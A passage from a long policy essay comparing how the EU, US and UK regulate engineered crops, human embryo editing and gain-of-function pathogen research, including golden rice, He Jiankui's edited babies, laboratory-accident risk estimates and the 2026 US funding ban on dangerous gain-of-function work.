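The draft would still leave the older gap in who must comply, because it would bind only institutions with NIH funding and encourage others to follow. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

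### Process and product in crop law

A government can decide whether to regulate a crop based on how breeders made it (a process trigger) or on its characteristics (a product trigger). Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI models.

The European Union chose to regulate organisms according to how they are made. Its 2001 law requires a risk assessment and authorisation for any genetically modified organism (GMO). The law exempts plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations across the genome, because farmers had grown such plants for decades. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO law covers plants made with newer mutation techniques, including gene editing. As a result, a wheat plant with one deliberate change needed authorisation, even though a plant with thousands of unknown changes from gamma rays was exempt.

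In principle, the United States bases regulation on the product rather than the method used to make it. Under a 1986 policy, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides and the FDA handles food. But USDA's authority covers plant pests, so its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates an engineered plant if any organism used to make it is a plant pest. Developers have often inserted genes using a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours. This brings the plant under the rule even though the bacterium is gone by the time anyone grows the plant.

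A developer could avoid the rule by using another method to insert genes. In 2011 APHIS decided it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass, because the Scotts company had used metal particles to shoot the new genes into the plant's cells and had used no DNA from plant pests. The same grass made with the bacterium would have needed approval.

### What it costs to approve a trait

The usual cost estimates come from surveys of the largest seed companies, which their trade association commissioned. In a 2011 survey by the consultants Phillips McDougall, companies reported spending an average of $136 million and 13.1 years to bring a new genetically engineered trait to market, including $35.1 million on regulatory tests and registration. An update by AgbioInvestor in 2022 put the total at 16.5 years and $115 million, including $43.2 million for regulation. High estimates help these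 companies lobby for looser rules. The companies also sell worldwide, so the figures include approvals in several countries.

Regulation accounts for well under half the money in both surveys, but it is a fixed cost, so it is hardest to recover on crops with small markets. If a developer earns $10 per hectare from a new trait, recovering $43.2 million requires 4.3 million hectares, about an eighth of the area that American farmers plant with maize in one year. For lettuce, every American field would have to grow the trait for more than thirty years. This helps explain why most engineered crops are maize, soybeans, cotton or oilseed rape with resistance to weedkillers or insects.

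Universities and charities face the same obstacle. The American chestnut was once among the most common trees in the eastern United States, until a fungus killed billions of them. Scientists at the State University of New York engineered a tree to tolerate the fungus and petitioned APHIS in January 2020. APHIS deregulated the tree only in 2026, as ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026) reports. Part of the delay was due to a mix-up. In 2023 the developers learned that they had been testing a different line from the one in their petition.

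### The safety evidence

In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the most thorough review of engineered crops. A committee of twenty examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than other foods. As one test, the committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism and food allergies in North America, where people had eaten such foods since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It found no pattern that engineered food would explain.

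Comparisons of whole populations cannot detect small effects, because the populations' diets and medical care differ in many other ways. But animal experiments and chemical analysis supported the same conclusion. The committee did find that heavy reliance on weedkiller-resistant crops had encouraged resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers. These weeds result from how farmers use the crops, and conventional breeders have also produced weedkiller-resistant varieties.

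Defenders of advance testing can cite a soybean that the seed company Pioneer developed in the 1990s, using a gene from the Brazil nut to improve animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein triggered allergies to Brazil nuts, and the company abandoned the plant. A short check for known allergens was enough to find the problem, so the case supports a basic safety review better than it supports a decade of testing for every trait.

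There is also an economic argument for controlling field trials. In 2006 traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the American harvest, foreign buyers refused shipments, and the developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. Nobody fell ill, and the loss arose because other countries would not accept an unapproved crop. Looser rules abroad would have prevented much of it, but American farmers had no control over those rules.

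The National Academies committee recommended that regulators look at a plant's new characteristics and possible hazards, whatever method produced it. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) states that decades of reviews have found no materially different plant-pest risks in engineered plants. Much of the extra regulation of ordinary engineered traits therefore looks excessive by the marginal test.

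### Golden rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within twelve months. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States have accepted the rice as safe to eat. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 until the developers could prove that the rice was safe.

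Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that golden rice could save between 5,500 and 40,000 lives a year in India, depending on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene survived storage and cooking. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade's delay. Potrykus said regulation had delayed the rice by many years without making it safer.

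The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, arguing that the rice was late mainly because it was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a version with about twenty times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into local varieties, and the first line they chose yielded poorly in Philippine trials. They replaced it and applied for approval of the new line only in 2017.

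This objection seriously weakens Wesseler and Zilberman's figure, which assumes the rice was available from the early 2000s. Regulators still bear some responsibility for the delay. Strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding, and because each approval covers a single insertion of the gene, the developers had to commit early to one line. The four years from application to permit were also long for a plant whose only intended new trait was a nutrient found in carrots.

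Other critics prefer vitamin capsules, fortified food and more varied diets, which have already reduced the deficiency in many places. These measures miss some children, and governments could use the rice as well. However, the estimates of lives saved come from models, and no trial has shown that growing golden rice reduces deaths. Delay probably led to deaths, but fewer than the best-known figure implies, and nobody can reliably say how many were due to regulation.

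### Crop reform in Europe and England

The European Union has partly abandoned its process trigger. The European Commission reports that a new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. It covers plants altered by targeted mutation or by adding genes from a plant that could breed with them naturally. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants.

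- Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. After officials verify this, the GMO law no longer applies to them. Seed bags need a label, but food does not.
- Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and a member state may ban their cultivation.

A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. This restriction is a product trigger, because it depends on the plant's traits. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, a rule that has more to do with what buyers of organic food expect than with safety.

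According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law. These include golden rice, which contains genes from maize and a bacterium. Most of the evidence the National Academies reviewed concerned this type of crop, which means the EU has loosened its rules for the newer plants while keeping them for those with the longest safety record.

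England's rules for "precision bred" plants, those with changes that could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding, took effect earlier, on 13 November 2025, according to the government's *Precision breeding register* (2025). The environment secretary must first confirm that a plant qualifies, after an expert committee has had up to 90 days to advise. Anyone who wants to sell the plant as food or feed must then obtain a separate authorisation, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Precision bred organisms application guidance*.

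Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, developed the first crop to complete the first step, a barley with more oil in its tissues, according to Crop GE Regulations' *First English crop to receive a Precision Bred Organism*. In July 2026 the environment department, Defra, confirmed the precision bred status of a plant from the John Innes Centre (Defra's *Confirmation of Precision Bred Status* (2026)). Two public institutes have therefore used the procedure within its first year, which suggests that developers other than large seed companies can afford it.

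### The American rule that a court struck down

In 2020 APHIS tried to adopt a real product trigger with a rule called SECURE, which based regulation on a plant's properties and exempted changes that conventional breeding could achieve. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the court found that the agency had acted arbitrarily by exempting plants that breeders could have produced conventionally and by not using its power over noxious weeds, which would have let it consider whether an engineered plant might itself become a weed.

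APHIS therefore returned to its older regulations (Congressional Research Service, *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). A developer who wants to sell a plant freely must again petition the agency and show that the plant is not a pest. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one such petition, which the agency announced on 9 November.

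A proposed "Efficiency Rule" would spare developers a second review when they insert the same trait into a plant again, and would drop USDA's controls on products that the EPA already regulates (APHIS). In May 2026 USDA also asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered plants from conventional ones. If it stops, it will need to explain its reasons more carefully than it did for its 2020 rule, because the court objected to that rule's justification.

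### He Jiankui and the state of embryo editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics can prevent a father from passing on the virus without gene editing. The edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV.

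A court later revealed that a third gene-edited baby had been born. He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the embryos, served three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that this repair often goes badly in embryos. When the group tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness, about half the embryos failed to repair the gene, and some lost the whole chromosome (Zimmer 2026, *New York Times*).

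In June 2026 the group reported much better results with base editing, which swaps one letter of DNA for another without cutting both strands. The embryos had no large deletions or abnormal chromosomes. But they survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, and most were mosaics, with the edit in some cells but not others.

Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ genetically, is a particular problem in fertility clinics because they test embryos by removing only a few cells. Those cells may carry the correction while the cells that form the heart or brain do not. Egli's team thinks that editing within five to twelve hours of fertilisation could prevent mosaicism. In *Off Target*, The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, criticised the publicity around the work for making embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. *Nature* has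 since published the study, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*.

### American and British law on embryos

The United States has no law that forbids edited babies outright, but since 2015 Congress has added a rider, a paragraph restricting the FDA, to the annual law that funds the agency. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains that the rider forbids the agency to spend money even on receiving an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and that no such application may take effect. The ban lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

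Another rider bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Most American research rules are funding conditions, so privately funded experiments have little federal oversight, even though the law is as strict as possible about the pregnancies they would lead to. Universities usually send such work to an ethics committee, but the bioethicist Megan Allyse told Scientific American that no law requires it.

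Britain regulates both stages through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Scientists need its licence for any research on human embryos, whoever funds it, and must stop within 14 days of fertilisation. Transferring an edited embryo to a woman is a crime. In 2016 the authority licensed Kathy Niakan, then at the Francis Crick Institute, to edit embryos for research. The University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) reports using base editing to study a gene's role in early development.

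Britain has also used licensing to introduce one heritable technique, mitochondrial donation. To prevent certain fatal diseases, doctors replace the small part of the mother's DNA that lies outside the cell nucleus. Parliament legalised it in 2015 after years of reviews, and the authority approves each patient separately. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. The American rider prevents trials of the same treatment.

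### The companies

Several American companies have set out to edit human embryos for use in pregnancies. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed within about a year of launching because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that opposes heritable editing. Two others are active.

Preventive has raised about $30 million and says it will not begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. It has looked at places where the law is more permissive, such as the United Arab Emirates (Business Standard (2025)). Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. The new company says it will work only in the United States and under an independent ethics committee. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein (2026)) reports that the company hopes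 to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has suggested state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients take unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban. The plan looks weak because such laws generally cover only treatments that have passed a first clinical trial, and the rider makes that trial impossible.

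### A ban or licensed research

In May 2025 three international bodies representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, mainly for safety reasons. An error in an embryo can affect every cell of a person who never consented, and that person's children can inherit it. Researchers could detect some harms only by following people for decades. A scandal over damaged babies could also hurt the work of the bodies' members, who treat patients who are already born.

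Supporters of a ban add that few couples need the technique, because clinics can usually select a healthy embryo instead. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease. If a clinic tests five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is 1 in 1,024 (¼ to the fifth power). For a disease that needs only one faulty copy, such as Huntington's, that chance is usually 1 in 32. Selection is impossible only when every embryo would be affected, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis.

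Those who favour editing reply that many couples get fewer than five usable embryos. With two, the chance that both carry the Huntington's mutation is 1 in 4. They also consider it kinder to cure a disease before it does damage. Michelle Lynn Hall, a life sciences investor quoted in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, called for "a more liberal approach" on those grounds. Some also fear that a ban drives the work to countries with weaker oversight, as Preventive's interest in the Emirates suggests.

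For now, the balance of benefit and harm favours forbidding pregnancies with edited embryos. The benefit is small because most couples have a safer option, and the possible harm to the child is serious and hard to measure. Neither point justifies stopping laboratory research, which is the only way to learn whether mosaicism and toxicity can be overcome. Criteria for first use are better than a moratorium of fixed length, since nobody knows whether ten years will be enough. In 2020 an international commission set out such criteria, limiting any first use to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of a healthy embryo otherwise.

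Replacing the American ban with ordinary FDA licensing would be risky because the FDA does not control how doctors use a product after approval. Once the agency had approved embryo editing for one fatal disease, clinics might offer it for height or intelligence unless Congress forbade that. The British authority can license a technique disease by disease and patient by patient, so it could allow editing for the disease without allowing it for those traits. This is a strong reason to prefer a specialised licensing body, and a reasonable defence of the ban until the United States has one.

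### Why the laboratory rules loosened faster

Laboratory rules were easier to change because they were funding conditions, which NIH could revise by publishing a notice, without waiting for Congress. The EU's crop rules were law, and it took eight years from the court's ruling to adopt new ones, which do not apply until 2028. *Regulating revolutions* (Zakaria, 2024) uses the EU directive as an example of how hard it is to keep binding law in step with science. American crop rules were regulations, which opponents successfully challenged in court.

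The scientific questions differed as well. Rowe and Martin could test a specific fear in mice and publish an answer. Opponents of engineered crops worry about slow ecological effects, corporate control of seeds and the character of farming, which feeding trials cannot settle. Some of these concerns about agriculture are legitimate, but a safety review is a poor way to address them.

People's interests also affected regulation. The scientists slowed by the laboratory rules sat on the committees that revised those rules. European shoppers had little to gain from maize that saved farmers insecticide, and poor families who might have eaten golden rice had no say in European politics. Medicines made with the same techniques fared better. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Genetic Research and Applications*, the chairman of Britain's medicines regulator described Europe in 2016 as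 running at three speeds, with separate approval systems for medicine, industry and agriculture. By then the EU had licensed more than 40 antibody drugs, but its farmers grew only one engineered crop commercially, a maize the EU had approved in 1998.

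## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The US government wrote rules, separate from the NIH Guidelines, for experiments that deliberately make a dangerous pathogen more dangerous. It revised the rules several times and in July 2026 replaced them with a ban on federal funding for such experiments. The ban may stop some research that is very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but it does not prohibit experiments that someone else funds.

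### What the research is for

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, is harmless. The dispute is about the small part in which scientists make a pathogen cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new species. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains.

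The dispute became public in 2011. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each led a team that made a form of H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

Supporters said the experiments proved that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, which some virologists had doubted, and that health officials could use the results to decide what to look for in birds. Critics doubted that officials could do much with such a warning. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that safer methods, such as studying single proteins or comparing strains already found in nature, would yield most of the same knowledge.

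### The rules from 2011 to 2024

An American advisory board first asked both teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Dutch officials made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, an unusual use of export controls. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily halted the work until January 2013.

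The main American measures since then have all been funding conditions.

| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Review for possible misuse | Research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Review by a panel in the health department | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal |
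| May 2024 | Review in two tiers | Many more pathogens and kinds of experiment |
| July 2026 | Ban on funding | Any biological agent, if the research meets a two-part definition |

Akst reported in *Risky Research Review* that the government announced the first policy only months after the flu controversy began. The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories that came to light that summer. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled anthrax bacteria that colleagues wrongly believed were dead. Another CDC team contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to a laboratory that was not expecting a dangerous virus. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

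The 2017 framework let funding resume if the health department's panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Reason (2025) reports the long-standing complaint that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous work. One cause was the framework's definition of the pathogens it covered. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* pointed out that they had to be both highly contagious and highly lethal, although COVID-19 had killed on a huge scale with a fatality rate below 1%. A government advisory board was considering a wider definition by the autumn of 2022, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022).

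The 2024 policy adopted a wider definition, though a narrower one than officials had suggested the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected to the policy's "substantial new burdens". The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

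### Calculating the risk

The risk from one laboratory in one year is the product of three numbers:

Expected deaths = chance that a worker catches the pathogen × chance that this infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, put figures on this in 2014. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work on listed pathogens, or 0.2% a year. Models of flu epidemics suggested that one infected worker would start widespread transmission between 5% and 60% of the time. Together these give a yearly chance of a pandemic between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that a year of such work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. The lower figure corresponds to a pandemic that kills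 20 million people:

0.002 × 0.05 × 20,000,000 = 2,000

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the accident record of other laboratories did not apply to his. His staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1, and the hospital had antiviral drugs and a place to isolate anyone exposed. Allowing for these precautions, he estimated that the work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

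| | Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest estimate | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths, if a pandemic kills 20 million | 2,000 | 0.0006 |
| Value at $14.2 million per death | $28.4 billion | about $8,600 |

The two probabilities differ by a factor of more than three million, nearly all of it because they rest on different estimates of how much special precautions reduce the chance that the virus escapes the laboratory. Small samples explain little of the gap, since four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.5%, a tenfold range. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate, the chance that an infection spreads varies twelvefold and the number of deaths about seventyfold.

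Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an exceptionally careful one, and none of the four recorded infections had spread to anyone else. But the failure rates of separate precautions can be multiplied together only if the precautions fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in 100 times, both will fail together once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but a single mistake that defeats both can happen once in 100 times. The CDC accidents of 2014 involved mistakes of this kind, because people who think a sample is harmless do not put on the suit, use the sealed cabinet or go into quarantine afterwards.

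A figure between the two is more believable than either. If good precautions make the risk a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, it is 1 in a million a year. The expected loss is then 20 deaths a year, valued at $284 million, far more than a laboratory of this kind spends. Work at a laboratory whose results are worth $10 million a year passes the marginal test only if its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is below about 1 in 28 million.

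But the results could be worth much more than $10 million. If natural pandemics kill 20 million people every fifty years, or 400,000 a year on average, research that reduced the toll by just 0.005% would save 20 lives a year. By this calculation, the experiments are worth doing only when they produce useful knowledge that safer methods cannot. Supporters have seldom shown this for a particular experiment, though it would be hard to trace a better vaccine back to a single experiment.

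### How often laboratories have accidents

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one scientist's mother. An H1N1 flu virus that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a disease people normally catch from livestock.

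The overall rate is much harder to establish. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched the literature published from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections acquired in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. These figures are a minimum, because infected workers may have no symptoms or think they caught the illness at home, and institutions have little reason to publicise their mistakes.

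American rules for reporting laboratory accidents depend on what the laboratory works with and who funds it. Under the current NIH Guidelines, laboratories must report significant accidents within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report immediately if somebody is clearly exposed at biosafety level 2, or possibly exposed at level 3 or 4. Accidents with natural germs can fall outside the Guidelines, but a draft that NIH published in August 2026 would narrow this gap. A separate law requires reports about certain listed pathogens.

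Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate without a count of the hours people worked. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that NIH hired to assess gain-of-function research, concluded in 2016 that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would lead to infections. More years without a disaster will not resolve this uncertainty soon either. A thousand laboratory-years without an escape would still be compatible with a yearly rate as high as 0.3% per laboratory, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million laboratory-years without an escape.

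Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from animals or from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The answer is important for history and for relations with China, but policy on this research does not depend on it, because pathogens have escaped from laboratories before and COVID-19 showed how much damage a new virus can do.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these seven outcomes:

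1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening a useful immune response or the protection that a vaccine gives
3. making the agent resistant to treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

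It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of agricultural trade.

Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens or narrow definitions of a pandemic threat. This one covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, which closes a loophole because a list cannot include a virus that does not exist yet. But almost any study of drug resistance involves the third outcome, so separating a pandemic threat from a routine experiment depends mostly on the second condition. That condition is loose, and a footnote adds that officials should weigh the harm against any contribution to medical countermeasures.

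Another footnote extends the first outcome to mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread largely unchecked. Nobody can build one yet. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror organisms, recommended against trying to make them.

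No government has passed a law against mirror life, and some scientists think a ban would be premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. By the marginal test, the ban on mirror life is the easiest part of the policy to defend. The possible loss is enormous and irreversible, and the ban prevents little valuable research, because chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

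Researchers remain eligible for federal funding to design an agent on a computer unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor such work, including the use of artificial intelligence (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). Anyone who wants federal money to make the designed agent must go through the full procedure.

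### How a project gets approved

Some research does not meet the definition but could lead to one of the seven outcomes. The government may still fund it after a review.

1. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither, and attests to the answer in writing. Every application for federal life sciences money needs this, however harmless the subject.
2. If the work is potentially dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five specialists at the institution make a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
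3. A designated official at the institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.
4. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the seven outcomes. The plan has to change the experiment where necessary. It cannot simply describe how to do forbidden work safely.
5. A single review body for the whole government examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Emergencies and urgent matters of national security get a faster review.
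6. The agency decides. The institution's committee then checks the project at least once a year.

A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' attestations that their work raises no concern.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presented the ban as fulfilling a pledge he made before becoming NIH director. 虎嗅网 reports that he has also said agencies will no longer mark their own homework. That is partly true. The body's members must be named and free of conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy. However, the funding agencies set up the body, and it only advises them.

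An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Compliance also becomes material to payment under the False Claims Act, so the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who obtains funding by knowingly making false statements about compliance.

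Limits on work abroad cover more than pathogens. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", a group that includes China, or by restricted institutions or people outside the United States. Elsewhere, agencies must check that the foreign laboratory meets American standards. If a country's own oversight is inadequate, they may fund research that could threaten public health, the economy or national security only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work. These limits should discourage institutions from moving risky experiments to places with weaker rules, but they also stop harmless collaboration, such as a joint study of cancer cells with a laboratory in China.

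Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed NIH's guidance as awaited. Universities have until mid-January to set up their committees, so they may have little time to study the guidance first.

### The suspended projects and the critics

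The delay matters because some research has been on hold since 2025. NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research that May, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) told institutions to search their existing projects for such research. NIH would end support for it in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspend support elsewhere (University of Maine).

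NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and later paused at least several more. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so experts do not generally expect it to cause an explosive epidemic. 虎嗅网 reports that other suspended projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves. All the flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

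Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If the suspended work would have led to a treatment that cut deaths by 1%, each year of delay would mean over 10,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether it would have, but a blanket suspension is hard to justify for a disease that is already widespread and spreads slowly. Some of these experiments do need strict containment, because a drug-resistant strain could harm people near a laboratory.

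Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, but he is uneasy about these. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording allows both. An official who reads "negative societal consequences" broadly could refuse a study of a mild crop disease because it might disturb trade. An official who gives great weight to the footnote on medical countermeasures could approve an experiment like those of 2011 after accepting that it would help vaccine designers.

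Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thinks the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She points out that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. The policy partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't cover results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. But a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result risks the same five-year exclusion as one who lies. A cautious university may decide that a small project on a common germ isn't worth endangering all its federal funding.

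That kind of avoidance is probably the policy's largest drawback. Two hours of staff time on each of 50,000 applications, at $75 an hour, would come to only $7.5 million a year, but research that nobody proposes leaves no record. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* made the same objection to earlier proposals, warning that vague rules would lead scientists to avoid useful work. Experts also complained about vague wording in the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so the policy's drafters had more than a year's notice of the problem.

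*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy a single, clear standard and says it will not impede basic research. Allen Segal of ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training. Better facilities would help with most laboratory accidents, but they are a weaker answer for the few experiments where one failure could start a pandemic. A ban or a very demanding review is reasonable for those experiments. A sensible way to narrow the policy would be to reserve its strictest provisions for agents that could spread widely among people, livestock or crops, and leave work on other agents to ordinary biosafety committees.

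### What binds a privately funded laboratory

A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its research against the new definitions and report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous work funded from other sources. The government keeps those reports confidential as business information where appropriate. The policy encourages the university to stop such work but does not require it to. The older NIH Guidelines are stronger here because they set binding safety rules for an institution's privately funded experiments too.

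A 2022 dispute illustrates the gap. Researchers at Boston University had made a hybrid of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and NIH asked why the university had not consulted the agency first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. A city health agency had, however, approved the work under Boston's own rules. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report such a project if it met the policy's definitions, but could still carry it out.

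A company or foundation with no federal funding does not have to report. The policy "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar procedures. Failing to do so may count against it if it applies for federal money, but that matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

Some laws apply regardless of who funds the research. Anyone in the United States who possesses certain listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government and pass security checks. A few kinds of experiments with these agents need advance approval, and violators can go to prison. Export controls restrict sending dangerous agents and some equipment abroad, and federal law forbids making biological weapons. These laws don't cover a well-meaning private laboratory that works with an unlisted virus or makes a new one that no list describes. In 2023, Florida banned research that enhances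 potential pandemic pathogens, whoever funds it, but a laboratory can move to another state.

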